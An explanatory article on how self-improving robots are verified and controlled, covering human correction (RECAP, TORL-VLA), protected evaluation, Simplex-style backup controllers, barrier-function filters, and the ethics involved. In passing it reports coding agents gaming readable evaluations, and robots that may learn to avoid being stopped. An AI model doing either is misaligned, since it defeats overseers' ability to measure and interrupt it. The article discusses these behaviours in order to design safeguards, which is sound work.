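# Keeping Self-Improving Robots Safe: Methods of Verification and Control, and the Ethical and Social Concerns They Address

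## What a self-improving robot is, and what can go wrong

A self-improving robot gets better at its tasks by learning from its own experience and keeping what it has learned. Robots have not usually worked this way. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice for humanoid robots, in which engineers train the controllers in advance and then freeze them for months or years. Meanwhile, the robot's surroundings change, its joints wear, its sensors lose their calibration, and people ask it to do things that nobody planned for. A robot that keeps learning can adapt to some of these changes. But learning also changes the controller, so a robot that an inspector approved in March may be running a different, untested controller by April.

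Robots are also moving out of places where mistakes were easy to contain. In a factory, fences keep people away from the arm, and a worker can end an incident by pressing the emergency stop. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, point out that this does not hold in a home or a restaurant, where people and robots are always within reach of each other. Engineers can reduce accidents there but cannot rule them out, since a person may stand in a blind spot or a part may fail without warning. After an accident in a kitchen, someone has to deal with the consequences as well as stop the robot.

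### A robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Luo, Bai and colleagues, explains the field using a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. This simple example introduces most of the field's vocabulary.

The arm moves according to its policy, the learned controller that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, force readings) into its next movement. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a general policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot actions. Engineers build a VLA on top of a network that already relates pictures to text, and train it on many tasks.

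The simplest way to train a policy is from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's action in each recorded situation. Because the network learns only from those situations, the policy may not produce a good action if the gripper drifts slightly off the cup, into a position that no demonstration covers. Small errors can then add up until the gripper misses the cup. One remedy is intervention, in which a person takes over, corrects or stops the robot during a task. The recorded correction then supplies training data for the situation in which the policy failed. RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, uses such corrections as part of its training data.

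In reinforcement learning, the arm tries actions and receives a score for each outcome, say 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike a video game, a kitchen has no built-in score, so a real robot needs an evaluator to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The evaluator can be a person, a sensor check, a program or a learned model. If it scores failed grasps as stable, the arm learns to repeat them.

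A world model is a learned predictor of what an action will do, such as what the camera will show next or whether a touch will become a firm hold. It lets the robot compare several movements before making any of them, and lets the policy practise on imagined attempts without wearing anything out. Too much imagined practice can make the policy worse, however, as Luo and colleagues report for PlayWorld, a system built on thirty hours of a robot's autonomous play. Practice inside its world model raised success at folding a real towel from 10% to 75%. With further practice, the imagined reward could keep rising while success on the real robot fell, because the policy had adapted to small errors in the model's predictions. The success rates are imprecise because they rest on twenty real trials per version, but nobody would have noticed the decline without those trials.

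### Where experience leaves a change

A robot can miss a grasp for several reasons, and each calls for a repair in a different part of the system. If the policy never produces the motion that would save the grasp, a person's correction can add it. If the world model predicts a firm hold from a touch that is too light, new contact data can fix the prediction. If the robot has recovered from the same miss before but kept no record of how, it needs a store of skills, meaning saved motions or programs that it can reuse. If the robot keeps getting the wrong kind of repair, the fault lies in the learning procedure, which is the set of rules for choosing which attempts to collect, judging them and turning them into changes. ENPIRE, in which coding agents rewrite the software that trains a robot, changes this procedure.

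An update is any retained change to the robot's policy, code, memory or learning procedure. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two timescales in a deployed robot. On the fast one, from milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its controllers stay the same. On the slow one, from hours to months, it is updated. A quick recovery that leaves no trace after the attempt belongs to the fast timescale and is not an improvement. Comparing only the network's weights before and after an update would miss a new program in the skill store, even though that program also moves the arm.

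### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

A self-improving robot gets better at tasks by learning from its own experience, though its way of learning may stay fixed. In recursive self-improvement, the learning procedure also changes itself, and the changed procedure makes later improvements better. If the arm practises for a week under one training recipe and misses less often, it has improved itself, but a hundred more weeks under the same recipe would not make the improvement recursive.

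Luo and colleagues distinguish plain improvement from a better learning procedure using comparisons that an experimenter could run. J(L) is the success of a learner L, as measured by an evaluator that the system cannot tamper with. Plain improvement means that the updated arm beats the old one, or J(L′) > J(L). A better learning procedure has to pass a harder test, in which two identical arms start from the same point L₀ and get the same number of trials. One arm is trained by the old procedure P and the other by the new procedure P′, and the new procedure passes if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)).

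Recursion then adds two links, both concerning the improver. The improver is whatever revises the learning procedure, such as a person, a search program or a language model.

1. What the improver retains from past repairs must make its next procedures better. If I₀ is the improver before it gained that knowledge, I₁ the improver afterwards, and F a set of failures it has not met, then J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)), where J now scores the learner that the resulting procedure trains.
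2. The improver must also use the knowledge to improve itself. Let I₂ be the version that I₁ produces when it revises itself with the knowledge, and I₂* the version it produces when the experimenter withholds the knowledge. Then J(I₂(F)) must exceed both J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂*(F)). The comparison with I₂* isolates what the knowledge contributed.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second survey from October 2026, grades systems from L0 to L5 by what they change without human help and how far the resulting improvement extends.

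| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or lasting changes that depend on people | Not applicable |
| L1 | The models and software that carry out the task | The same task |
| L2 | Also its own learning procedure | The same task |
| L3 | The models and software that carry out the task | Across tasks |
| L4 | Also its own learning procedure | Across tasks |
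| L5 | As L4, and each revised procedure beats its predecessor from the same start and budget | Across tasks |

A test counts as "across tasks" only if the tasks require different sequences of skills. Grasping a cup from a table and grasping one from the top of a cabinet are therefore the same task. Grasping a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a new task, because the robot must first open the door. Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to seven published evaluation protocols and found that only two qualified as tests across tasks.

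The scale measures how independently a robot improves, not how dangerous it is. Zhou and colleagues assign L0 to any workflow whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling outcomes, because they want the higher levels to credit only what the robot does alone. Luo and colleagues are more permissive and allow human correction inside the loop. A robot that takes in a weekly batch of human corrections can sit at L0 and still differ from the machine its makers tested as much as any robot at L3 does.

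As of October 2026, neither survey had found a physical system with a demonstrated recursive gain. For the first link, the best results that Luo and colleagues found came from simulation and lacked the necessary control. For the second, researchers had used a fixed improver as the control only in experiments on digital systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The two surveys applied different criteria but draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate searches would be. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) sketches a more ambitious machine that would revise its memory, its tasks and even its body, and also states that no existing system realises the full loop.

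None of this shows that recursion in robots is far off. Some robot improvers already change their own notes and diagnostic tools, although nobody has yet isolated a gain from these changes. But the robots that need safeguards now are the ones that improve in the ordinary way, and safeguarding them is already difficult.

### Why methods from software do not carry over

When self-improving software proposes a change to its own code, automated tests can score the change. Many variants can run side by side, and the operator can usually restore the previous version if one fails. These advantages are reduced or lost when the software controls a robot.

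Physical trials take time and wear out the robot. Each attempt at the grasp occupies the arm and strains the gripper a little, and then a person or another learned routine has to put the cup back. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as the controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial lasted more than an hour. On other robots in the evaluation, overheating actuators and protective stops cut trials short. These constraints limit the number of trials, and a small number is weak evidence of reliability. Even if a robot succeeds in twenty trials out of twenty, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence.

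Sensors miss failures. A detector that checks only whether a cup has left the table will pass a grip that cracked it. The bad attempt then enters the training data as a success, and the next policy reproduces it, even if no one has cheated. In SEAR, a simulated system that explores on its own, one run saved a success check that was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts it passed. That run finished at 4.6% success, while two sister runs without the faulty check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. This shows how much one faulty check can lower a system's success rate, but a single run in simulation can't show how often this happens.

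Restoring a robot's earlier software does not undo physical damage, such as a cup it has crushed. It may not even restore the old behaviour, because the gripper may have worn since then, or the world model and stored skills may have changed and no longer fit the old policy. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring a matching set of components rather than a single file, and setting limits on trials before the first one begins.

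### Three aims, and four moments to act

Safety, verification and control are different things, though people often confuse them. Safety means that the robot does not injure people or break things, including itself. Verification means that somebody has produced evidence for a stated claim about the robot, and the claim holds only under the operating conditions (tasks, places, speeds, hardware and people) for which they established it. Control means that people can limit, correct, interrupt or refuse what the robot does and how it changes.

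Safety, verification and control can each be present while another is missing. A robot arm may never have hurt anyone even though nobody has checked it. A careful trial may verify that the arm lifts 99 cups in 100 without showing what it does to a hand that gets into the gripper. Someone at the stop button has control but may press it too late.

Updates can undo all three by accident. Many policies output scaled numbers, which software converts into motor commands, and retraining can shift the scale. An unedited limit in the old units may then permit a different movement. Luo and colleagues infer from cases like this that every update should come with a list of the safeguards that relied on the old version, and that someone should recheck them before the robot moves again.

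A safeguard can act at four moments. The earliest is during practice, when the arm is still exploring and its movements are least predictable. At this stage, engineers can limit speed and force, block off regions, or filter commands. In tests of a system called GLIDE, a person steered a real robot through three tasks, with ten attempts at each. Without guardrails, 0, 1 and 0 attempts succeeded; with refined guardrails, 7, 9 and 9 did. These counts measure successful attempts rather than injuries avoided, so they are evidence that guardrails can make practice productive, but only indirect evidence that they make it safe.

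When the system judges outcomes, the defence is protected evaluation, which the system being improved cannot read in advance, train on or alter. RLE-Bench, a simulated test in which coding agents develop robot software, shows why the system should not be able to read the evaluation in advance. The agents raised their scores on the evaluations they could consult, then lost between 19 and 41 points out of 100 when the testers introduced hidden disturbances.

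The next step is to decide whether to adopt an update. The rule for this decision is called a gate, and it can require new trials, a mathematical proof or a person's approval. A strict gate blocks harmful updates but also useful ones, which is a drawback if the robot keeps dropping things under its current policy.

While the robot is running, a safety filter can change or block a policy's command before it reaches the motors. If the learned policy becomes unsafe, a simpler, separately checked backup controller can take over. Zhou and colleagues caution that logs must record both what the policy proposed and what the robot did, because an unsafe policy can look safe when a filter keeps correcting it.

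Guarding only one of the moments is not enough, because the failures can chain together, as Luo and colleagues describe. The arm crushes an object while exploring, and an updated reset routine then puts the object down out of the gripper's reach. If the success check also does not detect the damage, the whole episode enters the training data as useful experience, and a filter on the finished policy would not have caught any of these failures.

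### Seven concerns

Engineers who write about these robots focus on physical damage. Kojima and colleagues survey only this, while Luo and colleagues briefly discuss consent and responsibility and acknowledge that safety engineering does not settle such questions. A fuller account has to assess every safeguard against seven concerns.

1. Bodily harm. An update that makes the arm faster, because speed raised its score, also makes it hit harder when somebody reaches for the same cup.
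2. Privacy and consent. A household robot learns from recordings of the household. OpenBot-Fleet, a navigation project, uploads data from robots that users operate in their homes, and a guest who walks through the picture may have agreed to nothing. Feng and colleagues likewise count the privacy of stored interaction histories among the unsolved problems.
3. Responsibility for harm. If the arm scalds someone the morning after an update, the blame could fall on the maker, on the owner who let it practise, or on a remote worker whose correction it learned from. Luo and colleagues want a record that links each update to its data, its tests and the decision to adopt it. (Such a record may itself contain footage of somebody's kitchen, so it helps here at some cost to privacy.)
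4. Fair treatment. Suppose a VLA has practised mostly on instructions in one accent. It will serve some members of a household worse than others, and if it learns only from its successes the gap may widen with every update.
5. Human authority over the machine. A robot that earns its reward by finishing the task can learn to avoid being stopped, since a stopped attempt earns nothing.
6. Work. A warehouse worker who corrects a robot's grasps may be training the machine that takes over the job. Kojima and colleagues see the other side as well: countries with ageing populations may need such robots to keep their workforce stable.
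7. Emotional dependence. A person who lives alone might come to rely on a household robot for company. An update that changed its manner overnight, or a company that withdrew it, would then cause a loss that no test of grasping would detect.

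## People correcting a robot as it learns: Physical Intelligence's RECAP

RECAP is a training method in which a robot practises a task while a person stands ready to take over. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds general policies for robots, used RECAP to teach pairs of robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The person's takeovers act as a safeguard and also provide training data.

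### From practice to a new policy

The method starts with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Engineers adapt it to one task with further demonstrations, then carry out three steps one or more times.

1. The robot attempts the task. It makes some attempts alone. During others, an expert operator watches and takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a mistake. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
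2. Engineers train a value function, a second network that looks at the camera images and predicts how far the robot is from success.
3. They retrain the policy on everything collected so far, with each action marked as better or worse than expected.

The value function learns from a simple score. Every time step costs one point, a successful ending costs nothing, and a failed ending costs a large fixed penalty. The value V of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps still to go, or a very low number if the attempt will probably fail. The advantage A of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next 50 steps, which last one second on these arms:

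A = (points scored over the 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps to a finished espresso, and one second later it predicts 300. Then A = −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the arm is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the arm fumbles the cup and the prediction instead rises to 420, then A = −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the latest practice data qualified. During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" along with the images and the instruction, and it learns which actions go with each label. When the robot works, the software gives the policy the positive label. Bad attempts are still useful in training because they provide examples for the negative label.

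RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. If an operator saves a cup by swinging it past somebody's face, the swing enters the training data as a good action.

### What the trials measured

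The team ran the method on four main tasks, with these amounts of practice:

| Task | What counted as success | Attempts during practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | The shirt folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with |
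| Double espresso | Every step completed within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 414 without corrections, 429 with |
| Factory boxes | A box folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds |

The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. After the model practised on the robot, its throughput more than doubled on varied laundry and espresso, and its failure rate fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. On boxes, throughput fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The team also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

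A separate experiment targeted the policy's tendency to fold an orange T-shirt incorrectly, for instance with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. They do not explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence that a robot can unlearn a fault without human help.

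All these figures measure productivity. A spilled coffee and a slow fold each count as one failure, and most failures in the box task came from running out of time. The score subtracts a point for every step, so it rewards speed, but it has no term for gentle contact. The team did not report collisions, contact forces or near misses. Even if no dangerous events occurred during the 13 hours of making espresso, their true rate could still be as high as about one every four hours, at 95% confidence.

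The dip in the box task also matters, because an update made the robot worse. Luo and colleagues describe a similar pattern elsewhere, in which extra data from a robot's own attempts often brings modest gains that level off and can reverse. RECAP has no gate to reject an update that makes the robot worse. A strict gate might have done some harm in this case, though, because the weaker policy collected the data for the second round, which brought the large gain.

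### The successor, π0.7

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published a newer model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), trained on a wider mixture of data that includes failed attempts and the output of earlier policies that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. People mark the segments that contain mistakes and score the quality of an attempt from 1 to 5, which replaces a simple positive or negative mark. When the robot works, its instructions can then specify a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

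People can also coach this model in words. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar task step by step, and engineers use the recorded instructions to train a higher-level policy that later gives the instructions itself. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a test with an air fryer, in which the model failed alone but succeeded with coaching. The Decoder questions how new this task was, because the training data include an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company says the single new model also matches the separate RECAP specialist models on laundry, espresso and boxes.

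Coaching makes it easier to teach a robot, but it is a weaker safeguard than a takeover because the arm may keep moving while the person is still talking.

### Practising with fewer corrections

A robot can also improve without anyone steering it. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) first trained a model on demonstrations to choose the next action and predict the number of steps left until success. The robot then practised, and the reward for each action was the amount by which that action reduced the predicted number of steps. An attempt counted as successful once the prediction fell below a small threshold.

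One of their tests used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes blocks around a table. Adding 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

People still recorded the demonstrations. During practice, one operator watched several robots and could end an attempt, for example when a robot was in a bad position. The operator no longer had to show the robot what to do instead. This saves a lot of labour, although each robot gets less of the operator's attention. That may be acceptable when robots push blocks, but it is riskier when they use an espresso machine, which can scald someone.

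The methods also differ in that RECAP relies on a person's label to judge the outcome, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model. Freezing the copy stops the standard from shifting as the policy changes, but the evaluation is still not protected, because the policy trains directly on the copy's predictions and can learn to exploit their errors. The predictions can respond to subtle failures. In one example they changed as soon as a part began to slip, although the slip was barely visible in one camera and invisible in the others, but a single example does not establish how often the copy misses a slip.

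### Why a rescue can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a gripper picks up an egg too loosely. The egg starts to slip, so the operator takes over, tightens the grip and sets the egg in its holder. If the learning method credits everything that came before this success, it also credits the loose grip, and the next policy will grip loosely more often.

In *TORL-VLA* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and several universities and institutes propose a remedy. Their robot acts in chunks of ten commands, each lasting half a second, and the software records whether the policy or a person issued each command. A network called a critic predicts the future reward of each chunk. Normally, it learns from this target:

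target = R + γ¹⁰ × Q(next chunk)

Here R is the reward received during the chunk, Q is the critic's own prediction for what follows, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The researchers add a second critic, which they call intervention-censored. When a person takes over straight after a chunk that the policy mostly controlled, the second critic drops the Q term and subtracts a penalty of 1:

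target = R − 1

Suppose the person finishes the task two seconds after the loose grip began, and success earns a reward of 1. An ordinary critic would eventually value the loose grip at about 0.67 (0.99 to the power of 40), while the censored critic would value it at −1. The critic learns the values of earlier chunks from its predictions for later ones, so the penalty also spreads backwards, fading with distance. The policy still learns to imitate the person's correction.

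The researchers tested the system on an arm with touch sensors in its fingertips. It had to put a coffee cup in a tight holder, close a latch and place an egg. It completed the whole sequence in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 12 for the general policy it started from. Without the censored critic, successes on the three parts fell from 30 to 27, 29 to 26 and 30 to 28, each out of 30 attempts. Any one of these drops could be luck, but the combined drop from 89 to 81 successes in 90 attempts is better evidence that the critic helped. That evidence still comes from one reported result per version.

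The egg task also shows why success rates are a poor measure of safety. One comparison method, RLT, practised without the censored critic and without touch readings in its online learning. It succeeded with the egg 25 times out of 30, exactly as often as a touch-aware policy that had not practised at all. But three of RLT's five failures came from gripping so hard that the egg broke, while the unpractised policy mostly failed by grasping in the wrong place. (RLT lacked two things, so the broken eggs cannot be blamed on wrongly assigned credit alone.)

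RECAP can probably make the same mistake, though less severely than a method that credits every action in an attempt equally. Its value function learns from how attempts end, and rescued attempts tend to end well. If a rescue falls within the one-second window, the advantage of the last actions before it includes progress the person made. Attempts without an operator have the opposite effect, because a slip in them often leads to failure. Amin and colleagues did not measure the net effect.

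### Who decides when the robot needs help

The censored critic depends on operators taking over at the right moments, which *TORL-VLA* lists among its assumptions. A nervous operator who interrupts a sound grasp marks it as bad, and a bad grasp goes unpenalized if the operator isn't watching.

In RECAP, the operator decides when to take over. The same is true of HIL-SERL, a method published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, in which a person watches a robot practise by reinforcement learning and steps in when they think it necessary. In ThriftyDAgger, an older method, the software decides when to call a person. It estimates how unfamiliar the situation is, based on how much several trained copies of the policy disagree, and how likely the task is to fail. It calls a person if either estimate crosses a threshold. Engineers tune the thresholds to a limit on how often the robot may interrupt people.

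When the robot asks for help, its operator does not have to watch it constantly, which makes it practical to supervise several robots. But the robot has to recognise when it is in trouble. If all the copies of the policy agree on the same wrong action and the failure estimate is also wrong, the robot will not ask for help. Setting a limit on calls to suit the operator's workload does not ensure safety either, because the number of dangerous moments in a day does not depend on how many calls the operator can answer.

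With either approach, a person has to intervene before the robot touches something it shouldn't. Someone must notice the problem, understand it and take the controls, and then the arm must stop. If that takes one second, a gripper moving at 50 centimetres per second travels half a metre. The robot may ask for help before a person would have noticed the danger, but the person then needs time to work out what is going on.

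The RECAP and *TORL-VLA* trials don't establish how often help comes in time, because neither team reports the interval between takeover and contact. *TORL-VLA* lists unsafe contact as one of the usual reasons for a takeover, so at least some takeovers happen after contact. It also notes that a scene can look close to success on camera when the grip has already gone wrong, which is also a problem for an operator who judges by sight. A direct test would stage hazards, such as a dummy hand entering the workspace, and record the times of the alert, the takeover and the contact.

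### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

People should need to take over less often as a policy improves, but they also take over less often if they get bored or trust the robot too much. A falling number of takeovers therefore doesn't by itself show that the robot is safer. In *TORL-VLA*'s practice at locking the latch, 125 of 162 attempts included at least one takeover, which gives an operator good reason to stay alert, and much more reason than seeing one problem a week would.

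Speed can reduce the count as well. For T-shirts and shorts, the RECAP team used no corrections at all. Amin and colleagues explain that as the policy approached the speed of an expert operator, it became hard to provide any. So the absence of takeovers there is partly a sign that people could no longer keep up. (A policy that pays a penalty for each takeover might also learn to avoid interruption instead of danger, a problem that returns with stop buttons.)

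Takeover counts would be stronger evidence if someone other than the operator also reviewed a separate record of contact forces, dropped objects and near misses. As a safeguard, human correction is best suited to visible mistakes that develop slowly. The robot also needs automatic limits on speed and force to protect against fast collisions.

### Who does the correcting, and what happens to jobs

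RECAP takes a lot of human work. Across the four main tasks, the robots made about 4,100 practice attempts. Operators supplied corrections in 1,436 of them, and every attempt needed a label. People also had to reset the scene between attempts. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar reliance on human work across robot learning, where people collect and review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and usually choose which update to adopt.

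Amin and colleagues thank their robot operators and technicians but do not describe these workers' pay, hours or contracts, or say whether operators could refuse to have their movements used for training. Several of the people credited with data collection also trained the policies, so the developers did some of the data work themselves.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a trial service that lets outside developers upload their own data, adapt the company's latest models and run them on their own robots. Each developer will presumably set the terms for the people who produce its data. Those terms raise further questions when remote operators can see into private homes, as with 1X's NEO.

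Workers may be training their replacements in two ways. Operators reduce the need for their own job when their corrections work, and the Google DeepMind system already lets one person watch several robots. Demand for operators could still grow if the number of robots rises faster than the supervision each one needs falls. For example, four times as many robots, each needing half as much supervision, would require twice as many operators. Factory packers face a more direct threat, because the box-folding robot learned in a real factory on boxes used for packaging. Amin and colleagues do not report whether the factory's own packers supplied any corrections, or what happened to their jobs. Spoken coaching could make it more common for workers to train their replacements, since someone who knows the work could teach a robot without learning to operate it remotely.

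The evidence from 2025 and 2026 measures how well robots perform tasks rather than their effect on employment. According to The Decoder, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot. Because those people were operating an unfamiliar robot, the comparison does not show that π0.7 can match someone folding by hand. It also leaves out the labour of loading, resetting and repairing the robot.

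Commercial use seems to be at an early stage, at least for Physical Intelligence. In *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, Dina (2026) reported in late October that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. Because the company had no revenue, its robots have probably not displaced many workers so far, though other makers may be further along. The valuation reflects what investors expect these robots to do, and Kojima and colleagues' argument that ageing countries will need them is also about the future. Measuring the effect on jobs would require comparing employment, hours and wages at workplaces that adopt the robots with those at similar workplaces that do not.

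## A safety filter and a backup controller around a learning policy: the Neural Simplex Architecture

Software on the robot can check each command before the motors carry it out, so it can react much faster than a human operator. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) designed such a check for a controller that keeps learning. That controller drives the robot most of the time, but a simpler backup, which engineers have checked in advance, takes over when a command would be dangerous.

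The design builds on an older one called Simplex, in which the backup stays in control after a takeover until a person re-enables the controller it replaced. That keeps the robot safe, but the robot may never finish its task, and nothing corrects the fault that caused the takeover. Phan and colleagues' version retrains the policy while the backup is running, then automatically returns control to it.

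### How control changes hands

A backup controller can prevent a crash only if it takes over early enough. The situations from which it can still keep the robot safe make up its recoverable region. In one test case, a small wheeled rover's backup controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 0.2 m at its top speed of 0.8 m/s with a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². Phan and colleagues also wanted the rover to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and they allowed another 0.01 m for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams. So at full speed, the rover is recoverable only while the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

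The software repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an acceleration.
2. A decision module simulates the next tenth of a second. If the command would take the rover out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over and the rover never carries out the command.
3. The backup brakes to a stop, turns the rover to a clear heading and drives that way. Meanwhile, the learned controller goes on proposing commands that have no effect on the rover. The training software simulates one step of each, scores the result and retrains the network. A command that would have left the recoverable region costs 20,000 points, and one that reaches the target earns 10,000.
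4. Control returns to the learned controller once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance that the rover covers in five steps at top speed, and it keeps the two controllers from swapping back and forth.

This arrangement suits a self-improving robot because the safety argument depends on the model of the rover, the sensor readings and the brakes, not on what the network has learned. Even if retraining changes every weight in the policy, the decision module will still reject a command that would take the rover out of the recoverable region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of Simplex as letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

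### Tests on a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues ran the rover in simulation from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the learned controller without the backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

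After the first 20,000 updates, the controller proposed fewer dangerous commands but ran out of time in 49 runs, up from 35. Even so, the 71,000 updates improved the controller more than another three million steps of ordinary training did, probably because the updates concentrated on the places where it had gone wrong.

The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once given, so the backup's only safe action is to switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained controller. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the backup, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one never did.

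The artificial pancreas also shows that a formal guarantee can cover only part of what safety requires. Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the decision module checks only whether it could fall below 4. If the insulin pump stayed off, the patient would be protected from low blood sugar while their level climbed past the upper limit. Returning control to the learning policy is therefore part of the treatment, but the guarantee does not cover it.

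### Four-legged robots that learn outdoors

Neither of these tests used hardware, where the model of the machine is never exact. Later researchers applied the same switching idea to real four-legged robots. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a robot that kept learning with a backup controller stayed within its safety limits, while a comparison robot that learned for 20 episodes without a backup did not reliably stay within them.

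*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) addresses the problem of the inexact model directly. (Lui Sha led the work on the original Simplex.) Each time its backup controller takes over, the controller updates its physical model of the robot from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control rule from it. The backup also takes over before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, because computers and motors need time to respond. The proof that this works assumes the model's remaining error stays below a known bound. That assumption may fail in bad weather or on rough ground, so a further mechanism estimates the error and tries to compensate for it.

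The real robot learned indoors in 15-second episodes. It stayed safe when the team dropped weights of about 4 pounds onto its back, kicked it or pushed it from the side, although Mao and colleagues present these results in plots and videos and give no failure counts. In their simulation of rough terrain with patches of ice, the robot with the Neural Simplex design hit an obstacle. The new backup completed the course by itself in 55.5 seconds, while the full system, with the learned controller, took 45.3 seconds, so running the backup all the time would make the robot slower.

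A forest was harder. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) sent a real four-legged robot along a stony forest path for 20 learning trips under each of several systems. Under *Real-DRL*, which two of them had helped to design and which was presented as offering "assured safety", the robot lost its balance on 7 trips and collided with something on 2. Under their new system, CogRun, it had no falls or collisions and completed 19 trips, but on the other trip it entered ground it could not cross.

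CogRun's backup combines the *Real-DRL* controller with a route planner that avoids obstacles. Cai and colleagues don't say whether the rival systems also had the planner, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from a better backup and how much from better learning. Twenty trips are also too few to show that accidents are rare. The *Real-DRL* result is more informative, because that system had a proof and still failed on nearly half its trips once the ground no longer suited it.

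### Control barrier functions

A takeover interrupts the task even when a slightly slower movement would have been safe. A safety filter based on a control barrier function can make that smaller change. Engineers begin by writing a function h(x) of the robot's state x (its position, for example) that is positive or zero when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The safe set is then every state with h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

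dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The condition lets the safety margin h shrink, but more and more slowly as less of it remains. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never falls below zero. A larger α lets the robot approach the limit faster and brake later.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted. If u is the command sent to the motors, the filter finds the u that minimises

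‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to the condition on h. A command that is already allowed passes through unchanged.

Suppose that a gripper is moving towards a person who is standing still, and that it must stay at least 0.3 m away. With d as the distance between them, h = d − 0.3. If the gripper approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.3)

With α set to 2 per second, the gripper may approach the person at up to 1.4 m/s from 1.0 m away and 0.4 m/s from 0.5 m away, and it must stop approaching at 0.3 m. If the policy commands 0.6 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways at a distance of 0.5 m, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

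The example assumes that the arm can brake hard enough. To follow the limit from 1.0 m, the arm must at first slow down at 2.8 m/s², which may be impossible with a heavy load. The example also assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m/s to satisfy the condition at 0.5 m. A filter that doesn't account for the person's movement would still let the gripper approach at 0.4 m/s.

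### Filters on arms and humanoids

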